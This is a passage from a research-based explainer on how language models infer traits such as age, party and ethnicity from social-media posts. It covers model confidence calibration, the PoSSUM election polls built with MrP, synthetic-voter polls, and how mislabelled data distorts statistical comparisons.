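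People increasingly use models to polish their writing, which removes some clues about them and changes others. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) collected texts by people whose traits were known and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini rewrite them, using instructions such as rephrasing the text or correcting its grammar. They trained classifiers on the original texts and applied them to both versions. The table shows the average F1 scores.

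| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |

For age, rewriting removed most of the classifiers' advantage over guessing. It also made the classifiers more likely to label writers as older, as male and as Democrats, including writers who were Republicans. Because these errors lean in particular directions, they won't cancel out in the totals if many people polish their posts.

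Large language models might lose less accuracy than these classifiers did, because they can use meaning as well as style, and the rewriting kept the meaning of the texts almost unchanged. A grammar check wouldn't change what Dana's posts about her birthday and the Sabres reveal, but it would make a guess based on how she writes less accurate.

Some people alter their text to prevent such inferences. Besides the strings that provoke refusals, Yan and colleagues built a tool that rewrites revealing passages. One model tries to infer the trait and writes out its reasoning. The tool then measures which words a model weights most in making the inference, another model rewrites those parts, and the cycle repeats. Together with the added strings, this reduced accuracy from around 50% to below 5% on open models. Rewriting also lowered accuracy for models that run only on a company's servers, where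 users can't tune the strings.

Yan and colleagues point out a limit to rewriting. When a trait has only a few categories, as gender and income level usually do, a model can still guess from the cleaned-up text. A person who successfully hides their sex may therefore still get a label, with about an even chance that it is right.

### Time

Posts go out of date as people change. If Dana posted "43 today" three years ago, she now belongs in the 45–54 age group, and she may have moved, married or changed party since. A model given the post's date can correct her age but not the rest. PoSSUM gives GPT-4o the dates. *Polarization by Default* prompts models for a user's political leaning but lists the posts without dates, so a model can't tell whether an opinion is a week old or ten years old.

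The meaning of a clue can also change over time. Lee and colleagues, who tested how well models infer party, describe Taylor Swift and Tesla as cultural references that have become politicised. They found that entertainment-related subjects revealed more about party on Reddit than on Debate.org, and suggest this is partly because their Reddit posts were more recent. A model whose training data end before a brand or singer becomes political may miss the clue or link it to the wrong party, while one trained on recent data may read today's associations into a post from 2015.

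Models may misread posts about events that happened after their training data ends. This is inferred from how models learn, and none of these studies measures how many wrong labels it causes. Researchers could test it by running the same model on posts from before and after that cutoff. It is also one of the easier problems to reduce, because a prompt can include background on recent events and some models can search the web.

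Reference labels also go out of date, as in the test that relied on survey answers from 2018. Fixing this requires a new survey, because a better model would match the old answers less often.

### Whether confidence flags the wrong labels

Researchers could tolerate many of these errors if models reliably marked their doubtful answers. GPT-4o did this fairly well when Lee and colleagues had it infer political party, but the opposite was true for age and gender in Brianne Lee's experiment. The table shows how often each model matched an answer to the right writer, its average stated confidence, and the correlation between its confidence and being right. The correlations also cover versions of the task with extra context.

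| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Correlation between confidence and being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0.02 |

Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, and only slightly. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong, so a researcher who sent these models' least confident labels to a human checker would have sent the labels more likely to be correct. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was close to its accuracy, but its confidence in a particular answer was unrelated to whether that answer was right.

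The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Most of the texts in the party study contained little evidence and a few contained a lot, so a model could accurately estimate its chance of being right just from how much evidence a text contained. Brianne Lee used the same three short texts throughout, one of which contained a clue that pointed strongly to the wrong answer. Stated confidence may therefore be useful for finding accounts that reveal too little, but much less useful for finding people who don't fit the stereotype, whom a model mislabels most confidently.

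Asking for probabilities instead of a single answer didn't help the weaker models. GPT-4o gave the correct writer an average probability of 34%, about the same as an even split among the three writers, and DeepSeek V4 gave 25%. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident. It ranked the correct writer first 99% of the time but gave that writer an average probability of only 59%.

A model's explanations are no better as a warning of errors. After each session, Lee revealed the correct answers and asked the models to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 used "stereotype" or a variant in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence.

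Letting a model decline to answer may be more useful than asking for a confidence rating. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested four reasoning models on four sets of questions, then gave them the chance to abstain. In all 16 combinations of model and question set, the models abstained more often on questions they had answered wrongly. Those questions had known answers and did not involve inferring traits, so it is unclear whether models would show the same pattern for an account with a misleading clue.

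### What better models would fix

Some newer models are better at interpreting weak or misleading clues. GPT-4o, from 2024, matched 25% of Lee's answers correctly, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, matched 63% and was much less overconfident. But progress depends on what a company trains for as well as on the model's general ability. DeepSeek V4 came out well after GPT-4o and did no better. Panda and colleagues likewise found that larger models were not consistently more cautious about guessing.

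The strongest models still make some stereotyped inferences. When Lee told the models that the answers came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. Calling them answers to "a written survey" had no such effect. The model may have treated the college as evidence about the students' ages, but Lee did not test this. When Lee removed the list of three possible writers and asked for an age, Claude Fable 5 came within three years of the boy's age, or gave a range that included it, only 26% of the time, and GPT-4o never did. Much of the success at matching therefore came from having only three writers to choose from.

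Using several models would catch some of the remaining mistakes. Yang and Wang (2026) found in *Benchmark Illusion* that leading models with similar scores on a broad knowledge test still disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions. Disagreement between two models is a sign that a label needs checking, but agreement doesn't prove that the label is right.

More capable models should also handle irony better if they are given the whole conversation, and older posts better if they are given the dates. They still won't be able to tell which member of a household wrote a post. Companies may also train more capable models to refuse more often, which would leave researchers with fewer labels, from a less representative group of people.

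No model can determine Dana's race from posts that don't indicate it. A better model could use the racial makeup of Buffalo or of American nurses to estimate the probabilities more accurately, but those are facts about other people, so the most accurate entry for her race would still be "unknown".

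## Election polls built from inferred voters

A model that mislabels many individuals can still produce a good election forecast, because some of its mistakes cancel out and the pollster also uses census counts and past results. In 2024, PoSSUM, which polls X users by reading their accounts, picked the right winner in 50 of the 51 contests for president (the states and Washington, D.C.). But it estimated that Hispanic voters had moved 1 point towards the Republicans, while other polls put the shift at 19 points. Both results depend on the statistical method that turns a thousand labelled accounts into an estimate for a whole country.

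### From a lopsided sample to a state estimate

The method is *multilevel regression and post-stratification*, or MrP. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) calls it the dominant statistical approach to working out how different groups vote. It has four steps:

1. The pollster divides the population into *cells*, such as Black men in Alabama aged 55–64 with no degree, a household income of $50,000 to $75,000 and a Republican vote in 2016. A table called the *stratification frame* gives the number of people in each cell, mostly from census data.
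2. The pollster fits a regression to the sample, which estimates how each trait affects the vote.
3. The regression predicts the vote in every cell, including cells that contain nobody from the sample.
4. The pollster multiplies each prediction by the number of people in the cell and adds up the results for each state.

Suppose a pollster interviews 100 voters in one state. Eighty are under 45, and 48 of them (60%) support the Democrat. The other 20 are older, and 8 of them (40%) support the Democrat. The Democrat's support in the raw sample is 56%. But if only 40% of the state's voters are under 45, the estimate should be (0.4 × 60%) + (0.6 × 40%) = 48%, so the Democrat is predicted to lose.

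Eight people out of 20 is weak evidence, so the "multilevel" part of the method moves that 40% towards the figure for older voters in other states. The fewer people a group contains, the further its estimate moves. This *pooling* prevents erratic estimates for small groups, but it also makes unusual groups and states look more ordinary than they are.

In a poll like PoSSUM, a language model infers people's votes and the traits that decide their cell, both of which people report themselves in a normal poll. The cell for Dana, the invented nurse from Buffalo, depends on her state, sex, age, race, household income and 2020 vote, but her account gives good evidence for only the first three.

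Putting people in the wrong demographic cell can distort the estimate even if every inferred vote is correct. Suppose the pollster in the example had inferred people's ages and put 20 of the 80 younger voters, 12 of them Democrats, in the older group. The older group would then contain 40 people, 20 of them Democrats, so the Democrat would appear to have 50% support there. The estimate for the state would rise from 48% to 54%, and the poll would predict the wrong winner.

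### The model and the crowd workers

Roberto Cerina, who built PoSSUM, first tried the idea on the 2020 election with Raymond Duch of Oxford University. *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (Cerina and Duch, 2025) describes that test, and the journal version came out under the same title in March 2026.

The dataset contains 3 million tweets mentioning Trump or Biden, collected from 492,539 users during the 2020 campaign. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 later labelled 4,459 of those users from their name, location, profile text and ten tweets. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled 4,293 users, nearly all of whom GPT-3.5 also labelled. The workers could also see pictures and the dates of the tweets. Nobody asked the users themselves, so the comparison measures how often the model and the workers agreed, but not which was right.

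The table shows how the workers (rows) and the model (columns) labelled 3,537 users' votes in 2020.

| Workers' label | Model: Democrat | Model: Republican | Model: third party | Model: stayed home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,906 | 50 | 7 | 234 | 2,197 |
| Republican | 40 | 864 | 6 | 59 | 969 |
| Third party | 3 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 17 |
| Stayed home | 185 | 95 | 3 | 71 | 354 |
| Total | 2,134 | 1,009 | 28 | 366 | 3,537 |

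The model and the workers agreed on 2,853 users, or 80.7%. Some agreement would be expected by chance, because the workers labelled 62.1% of users Democrats and the model labelled 60.3%. If both had labelled users at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on "Democrat" for 62.1% × 60.3%, or 37.5%, of users. Adding the same calculation for the other labels brings the agreement expected by chance to 46.3%.

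*Cohen's kappa* measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Here, observed agreement is 80.7% and chance agreement is 46.3%, so kappa is (80.7 − 46.3) / (100 − 46.3), or 0.64.

That figure combines very different results. When the model and the workers both named a major party, they named the same one for 97% of users. But of the 354 people the workers thought would stay home, the model agreed on only 71. It called 185 of the others Democrats and 95 Republicans. Random labelling would have produced agreement on about 37 non-voters, so 71 is better than chance, but not by much. For agreement on whether each person voted at all, kappa is 0.11.

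Non-voters are harder to identify from their accounts than people who vote for a candidate, since few people announce that they plan to stay home. Everyone in this sample had also tweeted about a candidate at least ten times, which makes the non-voters look like voters.

Cerina and Duch built their own measure of agreement instead of relying on kappa, because kappa depends on how common each label is and, as a single number, doesn't show which labels cause the disagreement. Their measure estimates whether the model and the workers agreed more often than they disagreed, after accounting for each rater's habits. By that measure, agreement was more common than disagreement for every trait except education, but only moderately.

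They also estimated how a sample of 1,000 people would change if the model replaced a worker. As a yardstick, they simulated a second worker who agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.8. Compared with that, the model's sample would contain:

- 590 more people with household incomes above $100,000, and 579 fewer with incomes between $25,000 and $100,000
- 462 more people aged 45 to 64, 402 fewer under 45 and 60 fewer aged 65 or over
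- 183 more college graduates
- 264 fewer people who had voted Democratic in 2016, and 190 more who had not voted that year
- 55 more women

The totals for race and for the 2020 vote would not change significantly.

The income figure means that GPT-3.5 put at least 59% of users in the top bracket, which held about a third of American households at the time. X users are better off than average, so the workers may have guessed too low. But the result could also come from forcing GPT-3.5 to choose a bracket for every user, if it chose the most likely one whenever someone's tweets revealed nothing about money.

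The model and the workers therefore produced similar vote totals but quite different totals for several of the traits that determine a person's cell. MrP can correct a sample that contains too many rich people only if the pollster knows which people in it are rich.

### How close the 2020 estimates came

Cerina and Duch ran MrP on several sets of voters and compared each estimate with the election results, state by state. The figures are root-mean-square errors, a kind of average that gives large misses more weight, in the *margin*, the Republican share minus the Democratic share. The last column shows how often the true margin fell inside the range the method gave as 90% likely.

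| Source of the estimate | People | Error on the margin | 90% ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X users, labelled by GPT-3.5 from 10 tweets | 4,459 | 6 points | 65% |
| X users, labelled by GPT-3.5 from 5 tweets | 30,154 | 10 points | 14% |
| X users, labelled by the workers | 4,293 | 11 points | 47% |
| The workers' answers about their own votes | 2,492 | 9 points | 84% |
| American National Election Studies, a random-sample survey | 8,280 | 3 points | 100% |
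| Forecast by FiveThirtyEight, a polling website | n/a | 5 points | 88% |
| Uniform swing | n/a | 3 points | n/a |

They conclude that their estimates were on par with FiveThirtyEight's. The errors of 6 and 5 points are close, but the ranges from the labelled tweets were too narrow. The ranges were worst for the larger sample of 30,154 users, where the method gave a very narrow range around an estimate that leaned 9 points too far towards the Democrats. Adding users reduces random error but not the lean.

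For comparison, the *uniform swing* row adds the true national change between the two elections to each state's 2016 margin. Nobody could have made this forecast beforehand, because the national change wasn't yet known. But it came within 3 points using only the old results and the right national figure, without any information about individual voters. The correlation between estimated and actual state margins was 0.99 for both the uniform swing and the tweets labelled by GPT-3.5.

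Twitter users leaned Democratic, so Cerina and Duch added a correction that takes each party's national support from an outside estimate rather than from the tweets. Suppose 62% of the sampled users back the Democrat but national polls put the figure at 51%. The odds of finding a Democrat are 62 to 38 in the sample and 51 to 49 in the country, so the sample odds are 1.57 times too high. The correction divides the odds in every cell by 1.57, so a cell in which 70% of users back the Democrat becomes one in which 60% do. This works well if Democrats are overrepresented on Twitter to the same degree in every cell, and less well if, for instance, they are overrepresented mainly among the young.

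In simulations, the correction cut the extra error caused by an unrepresentative sample from 8.4 points to 2.8. In the real test, the outside estimate was the average of FiveThirtyEight's national predictions, so the overall level of the 2020 estimates came from polls of people who had answered questions. Cerina and Duch say their method is for estimating states and other small areas when a good national figure already exists.

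The estimates from tweets still explained 22% of the differences between states in how far the Democratic vote had moved since 2016, and a little over 40% for the Republican vote. FiveThirtyEight explained about 60% for both parties. So the labels seem to have held some information about which states had moved more, but much less than the polls did.

Even that may partly reflect hindsight, because GPT-3.5's training data run to September 2021, ten months after the election. Cerina and Duch accept that this probably affected its labels, but think it unlikely that the model steered the totals towards the known result. To do so, it would have had to infer that its separate answers were being combined into a sample.

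A model that can't tell how a man from rural Georgia voted may fall back on how such men did vote in 2020, and thousands of guesses like that would bring the totals closer to the result without any plan to do so. The workers had no such help, because they labelled the accounts in October and November 2020. Cerina and Duch attribute the model's advantage over the workers to better labelling, and suggest that long tasks tired the workers out. Hindsight could also explain part of the advantage, but not all of it, because GPT-3.5's estimates were nearly as poor as the workers' when it read only five tweets per person, even though its training data was the same.

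### The 2024 forecast

PoSSUM's 2024 polls avoided the problem of hindsight because the version of GPT-4o that did the labelling had finished training in October 2023, before either party had chosen a candidate. *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* (Cerina and Duch, 2024) reported the first two of the five polls three weeks before election day. The last poll ran from 17 to 26 October and covered a little over 1,050 users. Access to X for one poll cost about $200.

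The 2024 model also left out the correction that had taken its national level from other polls, but it did use past election results. Cerina added each person's 2020 vote to the traits that define a cell. The census doesn't record votes, so he used a 2022 survey of 60,000 people to estimate how many people in each cell had backed each party, then adjusted the numbers to match the official 2020 results in every state. The regression also included those state results directly.

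PoSSUM's final poll gave Donald Trump a 65% chance of winning and called 50 of the 51 contests correctly. Most states vote the same way from one election to the next, so repeating the 2020 winners would have got 45 right. Of the six that changed hands, PoSSUM correctly called Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and missed Nevada.

A simpler method would have called as many states correctly. PoSSUM estimated that the national margin had moved 2.5 points towards the Republicans since 2020, but the actual shift was 5.9. Adding 2.5 points to the Republican margin in every state's 2020 result also gives 50 correct calls. It gets Michigan wrong, which Joe Biden had won by 2.8 points, instead of Nevada, which he had won by 2.4. PoSSUM's estimate of the national shift was in the right direction and slightly closer to the truth than the polling company YouGov's estimate of 1.9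 points. But the 50 correct calls don't show that the posts revealed anything about particular states.

PoSSUM predicted winners more accurately than margins. Its typical error on the margin across all the contests was 7.3 points, and only 61% of its 90% ranges contained the result. Most of the error came from safe states, where pooling had pulled the estimates towards the average. If a state votes Republican by 30 points and the estimate is 20, the predicted winner is still right. In the seven swing states, the error was about 3 points, and only Arizona's result fell outside its range. Even so, PoSSUM could not rank those seven states by margin.

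The ranges were too narrow partly because the regression treats each inferred label as if the user had reported it. It accounts for the chance that a sample of 1,050 users is unusual, but not for the chance that GPT-4o mislabeled them.

Cerina compared PoSSUM with each of the other pollsters in the states that pollster had covered since 25 July, using the pollster's latest poll in each state. PoSSUM's error on the margin was lower than that of CNN (by 3.3 points), the Washington Post with George Mason University (1.8), YouGov (1.1), Marist (0.5) and the New York Times with Siena College (0.5). It was higher than that of Morning Consult (by 0.6 points), Trafalgar (0.7), Emerson (1.4), ActiVote (2.1) and AtlasIntel (2.2). Overall, PoSSUM did about as well as the average pollster.

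He thinks the comparison favours the other pollsters, because they choose which states to poll and may pick ones they know well. But PoSSUM had two advantages. Its last poll ended ten days before the election, while a rival's latest poll in some states could have been weeks or months older. PoSSUM's estimates also started from the 2020 result in each state.

PoSSUM also benefited from leaning less towards the Democrats than the most highly rated pollsters did, because polls in 2024 tended to underestimate Trump. The same lean would have made it less accurate in a year when polls underestimated the Democrats.

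PoSSUM clearly failed to measure support for minor candidates. Across all five polls, it overestimated Robert F. Kennedy Jr. by an average of 3.6 points per state and Cornel West by 3 points. Cerina offers several possible reasons. People who post about politics on X may like outsiders more than other voters do. GPT-4o's training data ended when Kennedy was polling well, before he dropped out and endorsed Trump in August 2024. Kennedy's name also stayed on the ballot in many states, so the prompt listed him as an ordinary choice. The prompts included some background, but didn't mention his withdrawal or endorsement. Adding a sentence about the endorsement might have fixed part of the problem, although Cerina did not test that.

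### The missing Hispanic Republicans

No official count shows how groups such as Hispanic voters or people under 25 voted, so Cerina checked PoSSUM's estimates for them against an average of other polls from the same weeks. The table shows how many points each group's margin moved towards the Republicans between 2020 and 2024, first in PoSSUM's estimates and then in the other polls. The national row uses the actual result instead of the poll average. A negative miss means that PoSSUM's estimate was too favourable to the Democrats. Cerina calculated the misses before rounding.

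| Group | Shift, PoSSUM | Shift, other polls | PoSSUM's miss | YouGov's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.5 | 5.9 | −3.3 | −4.0 |
| White | 1.9 | 3.9 | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| Black | 8.7 | 8.4 | +0.4 | −10.1 |
| Hispanic | 1.1 | 18.9 | −17.8 | −6.3 |
| Aged 18–25 | 1.9 | 21.4 | −19.5 | −9.8 |
| Aged 35–44 | 4.4 | 10.3 | −5.9 | −14.6 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.0 | −3.0 | +3.1 | +10.5 |
| College degree | 3.5 | 13.5 | −10.0 | n/a |

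Over the ten groups for which both have figures, PoSSUM missed by 5.3 points on average and YouGov by 6.1. But PoSSUM put the shift between 0 and 4.4 points for 11 of the 13 groups that Cerina checked. For the other two, Black voters and people aged 25 to 34, it found shifts of more than 8 points, and the other polls also found large shifts. A method that estimates a small shift for nearly every group will look accurate wherever the real shift was small, even if it misses most of the large ones.

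Part of PoSSUM's error for the youngest voters comes from the comparison, since many pollsters group them with people in their late twenties and early thirties. PoSSUM also had trouble finding enough young users to fill its quotas.

The error for Hispanic voters is harder to dismiss. Cerina suggests that GPT-4o may have labelled many right-leaning Hispanic users as white. Their accounts may have contained little that the model associates with Hispanic people, and the model may also have treated support for Republicans as a sign that a user wasn't from a minority, which would be stereotyping.

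An invented example shows how much this could distort a poll. Suppose a sample has 1,000 Hispanic voters, 450 Republicans and 550 Democrats, for a Republican margin of −10 points. If the model labels 40% of the Republicans and 10% of the Democrats as white, the group it still labels Hispanic has 270 Republicans and 495 Democrats, for a margin of −29 points. The group appears 19 points more Democratic than it is, even though every person's vote is correct.

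The 180 Republicans and 55 Democrats missing from that group now count as white. If there are 6,000 white voters with a Republican margin of 14 points, adding these 235 people raises the margin only to 15.5. Weighting both groups by their true sizes, as MrP does, gives an overall margin of 9.1 points instead of the true 10.6. The 19-point error for one group becomes a 1.5-point error in the total, which is easy to miss.

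More of the error would remain in a state with many Hispanic voters, and Cerina attributes PoSSUM's weak results in Nevada and Arizona to it. PoSSUM's quotas could increase the error. If the quota for white men of a certain age and income is already full, a Hispanic Republican whom GPT-4o mistakes for one of them is left out of the poll.

Cerina did not test this explanation, and doing so would require knowing how the users describe their own ethnicity. It is plausible, since Claude recognised only about a fifth of the Hispanic authors in the single-post test by Pagan and colleagues. Pooling could also have hidden the shift, since a sample of 1,050 people contains few Hispanic voters. But it didn't hide the shift among Black voters, another small group, which makes that somewhat less likely. Hispanic users who post about politics on X may also have moved less than other Hispanic voters. Better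 prompts might help with mislabelling, but if Hispanic users on X are unrepresentative, only drawing people from other sources would help.

Such errors are hard for a pollster to see during a campaign, as the case of education shows. During the pilot, Cerina had the impression that GPT-4o exaggerated the link between having no degree and supporting Trump, so he used income instead of education in the quotas and the regression. He now regrets not comparing the two properly. Education divided American voters sharply in 2024, and PoSSUM missed the shift among graduates by 10 points.

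### What a correct total proves about the labels

A total can be right even when many of the individual labels behind it are wrong. In the 2020 table, the workers counted 354 non-voters and the model counted 366, but only 71 people appear in both groups. At least one side must therefore have mislabeled many people, even though the totals are close.

A model can also label most people correctly and still get the total wrong. In a sample of 100 voters split evenly between Republicans and Democrats, a model that mislabels 5% of the Democrats and 15% of the Republicans is right about 90% of the people, a higher score than most in the tests of party and vote. But it counts 55 Democrats and 45 Republicans, which turns a tie into a 10-point Democratic lead. The accuracy of the total depends more on whether the two kinds of error balance than on how many errors there are.

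PoSSUM's regression combines the labels with census counts and the 2020 election results, which would keep its estimates for most states fairly sensible even if the labels were poor.

When Cerina dropped the users with highly speculative labels, 377 people were left in the final poll and its estimates became much worse. He argues that the speculative labels must contain real information, since adding pure noise would have lowered the accuracy. He concedes that the smaller sample explains some of the difference, because fewer people means more pooling.

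Inferred votes can carry information without reflecting the views of the people in the sample. If a model guesses that someone votes like most people of his apparent age, race and state, the guess moves the poll's total towards how such groups usually vote. But it doesn't show whether he has changed his mind since the last election, which is what a poll is meant to find out.

Cerina himself raises the objection that GPT-4o might have done as well without reading anyone's posts, by answering for imaginary voters described only by their demographics. In that case, PoSSUM's success would come from what the model had learned in training, and it might not carry over to an election that departs from old patterns.

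Two tests from the 2026 midterms used imaginary voters of this kind, and neither did well. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), including Cerina and Duch, invented people with biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news to read. They asked a model how each would vote for the House of Representatives and put the answers through MrP. This gave a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Polls generally understated the Democrats' advantage somewhat, according to Keeter's (2026) *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* for the Pew Research Center, so the gap between the invented voters and the actual result is probably less than 10 points.

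The other test covered 14 Senate races. For *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight invented 1,000 voters per state and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol predict their votes five weeks before the election. The typical error on the margin was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same date. The predictions had the right winner in 9 of the 14 races, and the polls in 10. Verasight sells surveys of real people, and one of the report's writers, G. Elliott Morris, had argued in 2024 that AI can't replace polls, so neither had an interest in the model doing well. But the test was fair in the most important respect, because the model could not have seen the outcome.

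These results are weak evidence that the posts helped PoSSUM in 2024, because the elections, models and methods were all different and the two tests missed in opposite directions. The invented House voters were more Democratic than the polls, while the invented Senate voters were 5.7 points too Republican.

Verasight's invented voters differed from each other in the right directions but by too little, and the model was worst at predicting young people, independents and those who had not voted in 2024. PoSSUM also found too little difference between groups and badly underestimated the shift among the young. GPT-3.5 and the crowd workers agreed least about non-voters. A model that reads posts seems to make many of the same errors as one that doesn't, at least for people who reveal little about themselves.

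An anonymous reviewer of the 2020 study made the general complaint that the purpose of polling is to learn from people, now, and that this model "does not learn, not from people, and not now". PoSSUM addresses part of that complaint, since its users are real, their posts were recent, and it detected a national shift that was not in GPT-4o's training data.

It is still unclear whether this method can follow opinion from week to week. In the 2020 test, the estimates based on ten tweets had a correlation with the daily polling average over the last 30 days of 0.83 for the Democrats but only 0.2 for the Republicans. In 2024, PoSSUM's five polls mostly did not rise and fall with the other polls. Five small polls are too few to be conclusive, though, and YouGov's polls did little better on the same test.

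The only published election polls built from post histories appear to be one done in hindsight and one in real time, both by the team that invented the method. A more informative trial would poll the same accounts twice before an election, once with the model reading the posts and once with it seeing only each person's demographics, with everything else the same. If the two polls came out equally close to the result, the posts would not have made the poll more accurate. The trial could also include some users who had told a survey how they planned to vote, to check whether the model labeled individuals correctly as well as whether the overall poll was accurate.

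## How wrong labels distort statistical results, and what corrects them

When a poll adds up inferred votes, mistakes in one direction can cancel out mistakes in the other. But in a comparison of two groups, if the model puts some people in the wrong group, each group becomes a mixture of both, and the difference between them usually looks smaller than it is.

### Why a difference shrinks

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether users aged 65 or over are more likely than younger users to share news stories. News sharing is visible on each account, but a model has to infer the user's age. In an invented sample of 1,000 users, 200 are 65 or over, and 50% of them (100) share news. Of the 800 younger users, 40% (320) do, so the true gap is 10 percentage points. The model correctly labels 80% of the older users but wrongly labels 10% of the younger ones as older.

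| True age | Labelled 65 or over | Labelled under 65 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 or over | 160 (80) | 40 (20) | 200 (100) |
| Under 65 | 80 (32) | 720 (288) | 800 (320) |
| Total | 240 (112) | 760 (308) | 1,000 (420) |

The model labels 880 users (88%) correctly, but a third of those it labels 65 or over are younger. Of the 240 users it labels 65 or over, 112 share news (46.7%), compared with 308 of the 760 it labels younger (40.5%). The researcher sees a gap of about 6 points instead of the true 10.

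The same result follows for any numbers. Call the share of positive labels that are right *P* and the share of negative labels that are right *N*. If older users share news at rate *a* and younger ones at rate *b*, then:

- the group labelled older shares news at rate *P* × *a* + (1 − *P*) × *b*
- the group labelled younger shares news at rate (1 − *N*) × *a* + *N* × *b*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the observed gap, (*P* + *N* − 1) × (*a* − *b*), where *a* − *b* is the true gap. In the example, *P* is 160/240, or 0.667, and *N* is 720/760, or 0.947, so the observed gap is 0.614 times the true gap. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) traces this formula to a 1973 paper by Aigner.

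The multiplier depends on how common the group is. If only 5% of users were 65 or over and the model made errors at the same rates, its accuracy would rise slightly, to 89.5%. But younger users mislabeled as 65 or over would outnumber the older users, so *P* would fall to 0.30. A 10-point gap would then appear as less than 3 points.

A larger sample doesn't correct this error. With 100,000 users, the researcher would still see a gap of about 6 points, but the margin of error would be under 1 point, so they would be confident in the wrong answer.

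When the researcher knows the groups, such as two states, and infers the outcome, such as how people voted, the multiplier is instead recall minus the false-positive rate, however common the outcome is. At the error rates above, it is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

### Errors that depend on the outcome

The formula assumes that people with wrong labels are typical of their true age group. In the example, the 40 older users the model mislabels share news as often as the 160 it labels correctly. When this assumption fails, statisticians call the errors *differential*, and the observed gap can be larger or smaller than the true gap, or reversed.

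If a model treats sharing news as a sign of being older, it will mislabel mostly younger users who share news and miss mostly older users who don't. A model might instead miss older users who do share news, because some of their accounts may consist almost entirely of links and contain little text from which to infer age. The cases in the table have the same number of errors and differ only in who is mislabelled.

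| Errors | Missed older users who share news | Mislabelled younger users who share news | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to sharing | 20 of 40 | 32 of 80 | 6 points |
| Model takes sharing as a sign of age | 10 of 40 | 48 of 80 | 20 points |
| Model misses mostly older sharers | 31 of 40 | 32 of 80 | 0 points |
| Model misses only older sharers | 40 of 40 | 32 of 80 | −5 points |

Accuracy is 88% in every row, and recall and the false-positive rate are also the same in every row. A researcher whose validation reports only these figures can't tell whether the estimated gap is too small, doubled, hidden or reversed.

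It also isn't enough to correct the observed gap. If the errors are unrelated to sharing, the researcher can divide the observed gap by 0.614 and recover the true 10 points. The same division turns 20 points into 33 in the second row, and in the last row it enlarges a gap that has the wrong sign.

Farahat, an economist at Yahoo, found errors of this kind in 35,618 LinkedIn job postings. To estimate the pay premium for remote jobs, he used a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to label each job as remote or not. The text of the postings supported about 95% of the "remote" labels, so a researcher who ran the usual test of checking a sample of them would have judged them accurate.

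Qwen missed 55% of the jobs that employers had marked as remote, and among similar postings, the ones it missed paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. It tended to catch short postings that announced remote work at the top and miss long ones that mentioned it only once, and the long postings were for better-paid jobs. Its labels showed remote jobs paying about 9% more than other jobs, compared with about 15% after correction. In the tenth of postings that most resembled remote jobs, its labels made remote jobs seem to pay less when they paid more.

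Farahat then changed the labels to see which errors mattered. Removing the false alarms didn't improve the estimate, but filling in the missed jobs eliminated the error in the estimate. Keeping the same number of misses but choosing them at random eliminated about two-thirds of it, so most of the error came from which jobs Qwen missed rather than how many.

This result comes from one dataset and one small model, and misses don't always matter most. In the news example with random errors, removing the false alarms would raise the observed gap from 6.1 points to 9.5, while removing the misses would raise it only to 7.1. Farahat shows mathematically that false alarms usually matter more when the group is rare and the errors are random, but that misses can matter more once the people missed are moderately different from the people caught. Researchers can tell which errors matter more only if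 they also check some of the negative labels.

Social-media data are prone to differential error because researchers often infer both the trait and the outcome from the same posts. PoSSUM, for example, infers age, income and vote this way.

### How often the conclusions are wrong

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They had 18 models label texts from 21 published datasets for 37 tasks, such as judging the ideology of a tweet or the stance of a post. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses of the form "texts in group A have this label more often than texts in group B", once with the human labels and once with each model's labels.

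*LLM hacking* means reaching a wrong conclusion because of how the researcher set up the model, by accident or on purpose. When researchers used model labels without a statistical correction, they found a significant difference in 30% to 38% of the cases where the human labels showed none. The usual significance threshold is meant to limit such false findings to 5%. Even GPT-4o, which had the lowest overall rate of wrong conclusions, missed 32% of the differences that the human labels showed and got the direction of another 4% wrong.

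If the models had made errors at the same rates in both groups, they would have shrunk real differences but not created new ones. Suppose 40% of the texts in each group express support for a policy. A model with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate on one group's texts labels 38% of them as supportive. If the same model has 90% recall and a 20% false-positive rate on the other group's texts, it labels 48% of them as supportive, which creates a false 10-point difference.

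Some of the false findings are less serious than they sound, because Baumann and colleagues treated a difference as absent if it was not statistically significant in the human labels. A small real difference that narrowly missed the threshold therefore counted as no difference. Wrong conclusions were most common near the threshold, where the rate of false findings approached 70%, but they also occurred when the human labels gave a clear answer.

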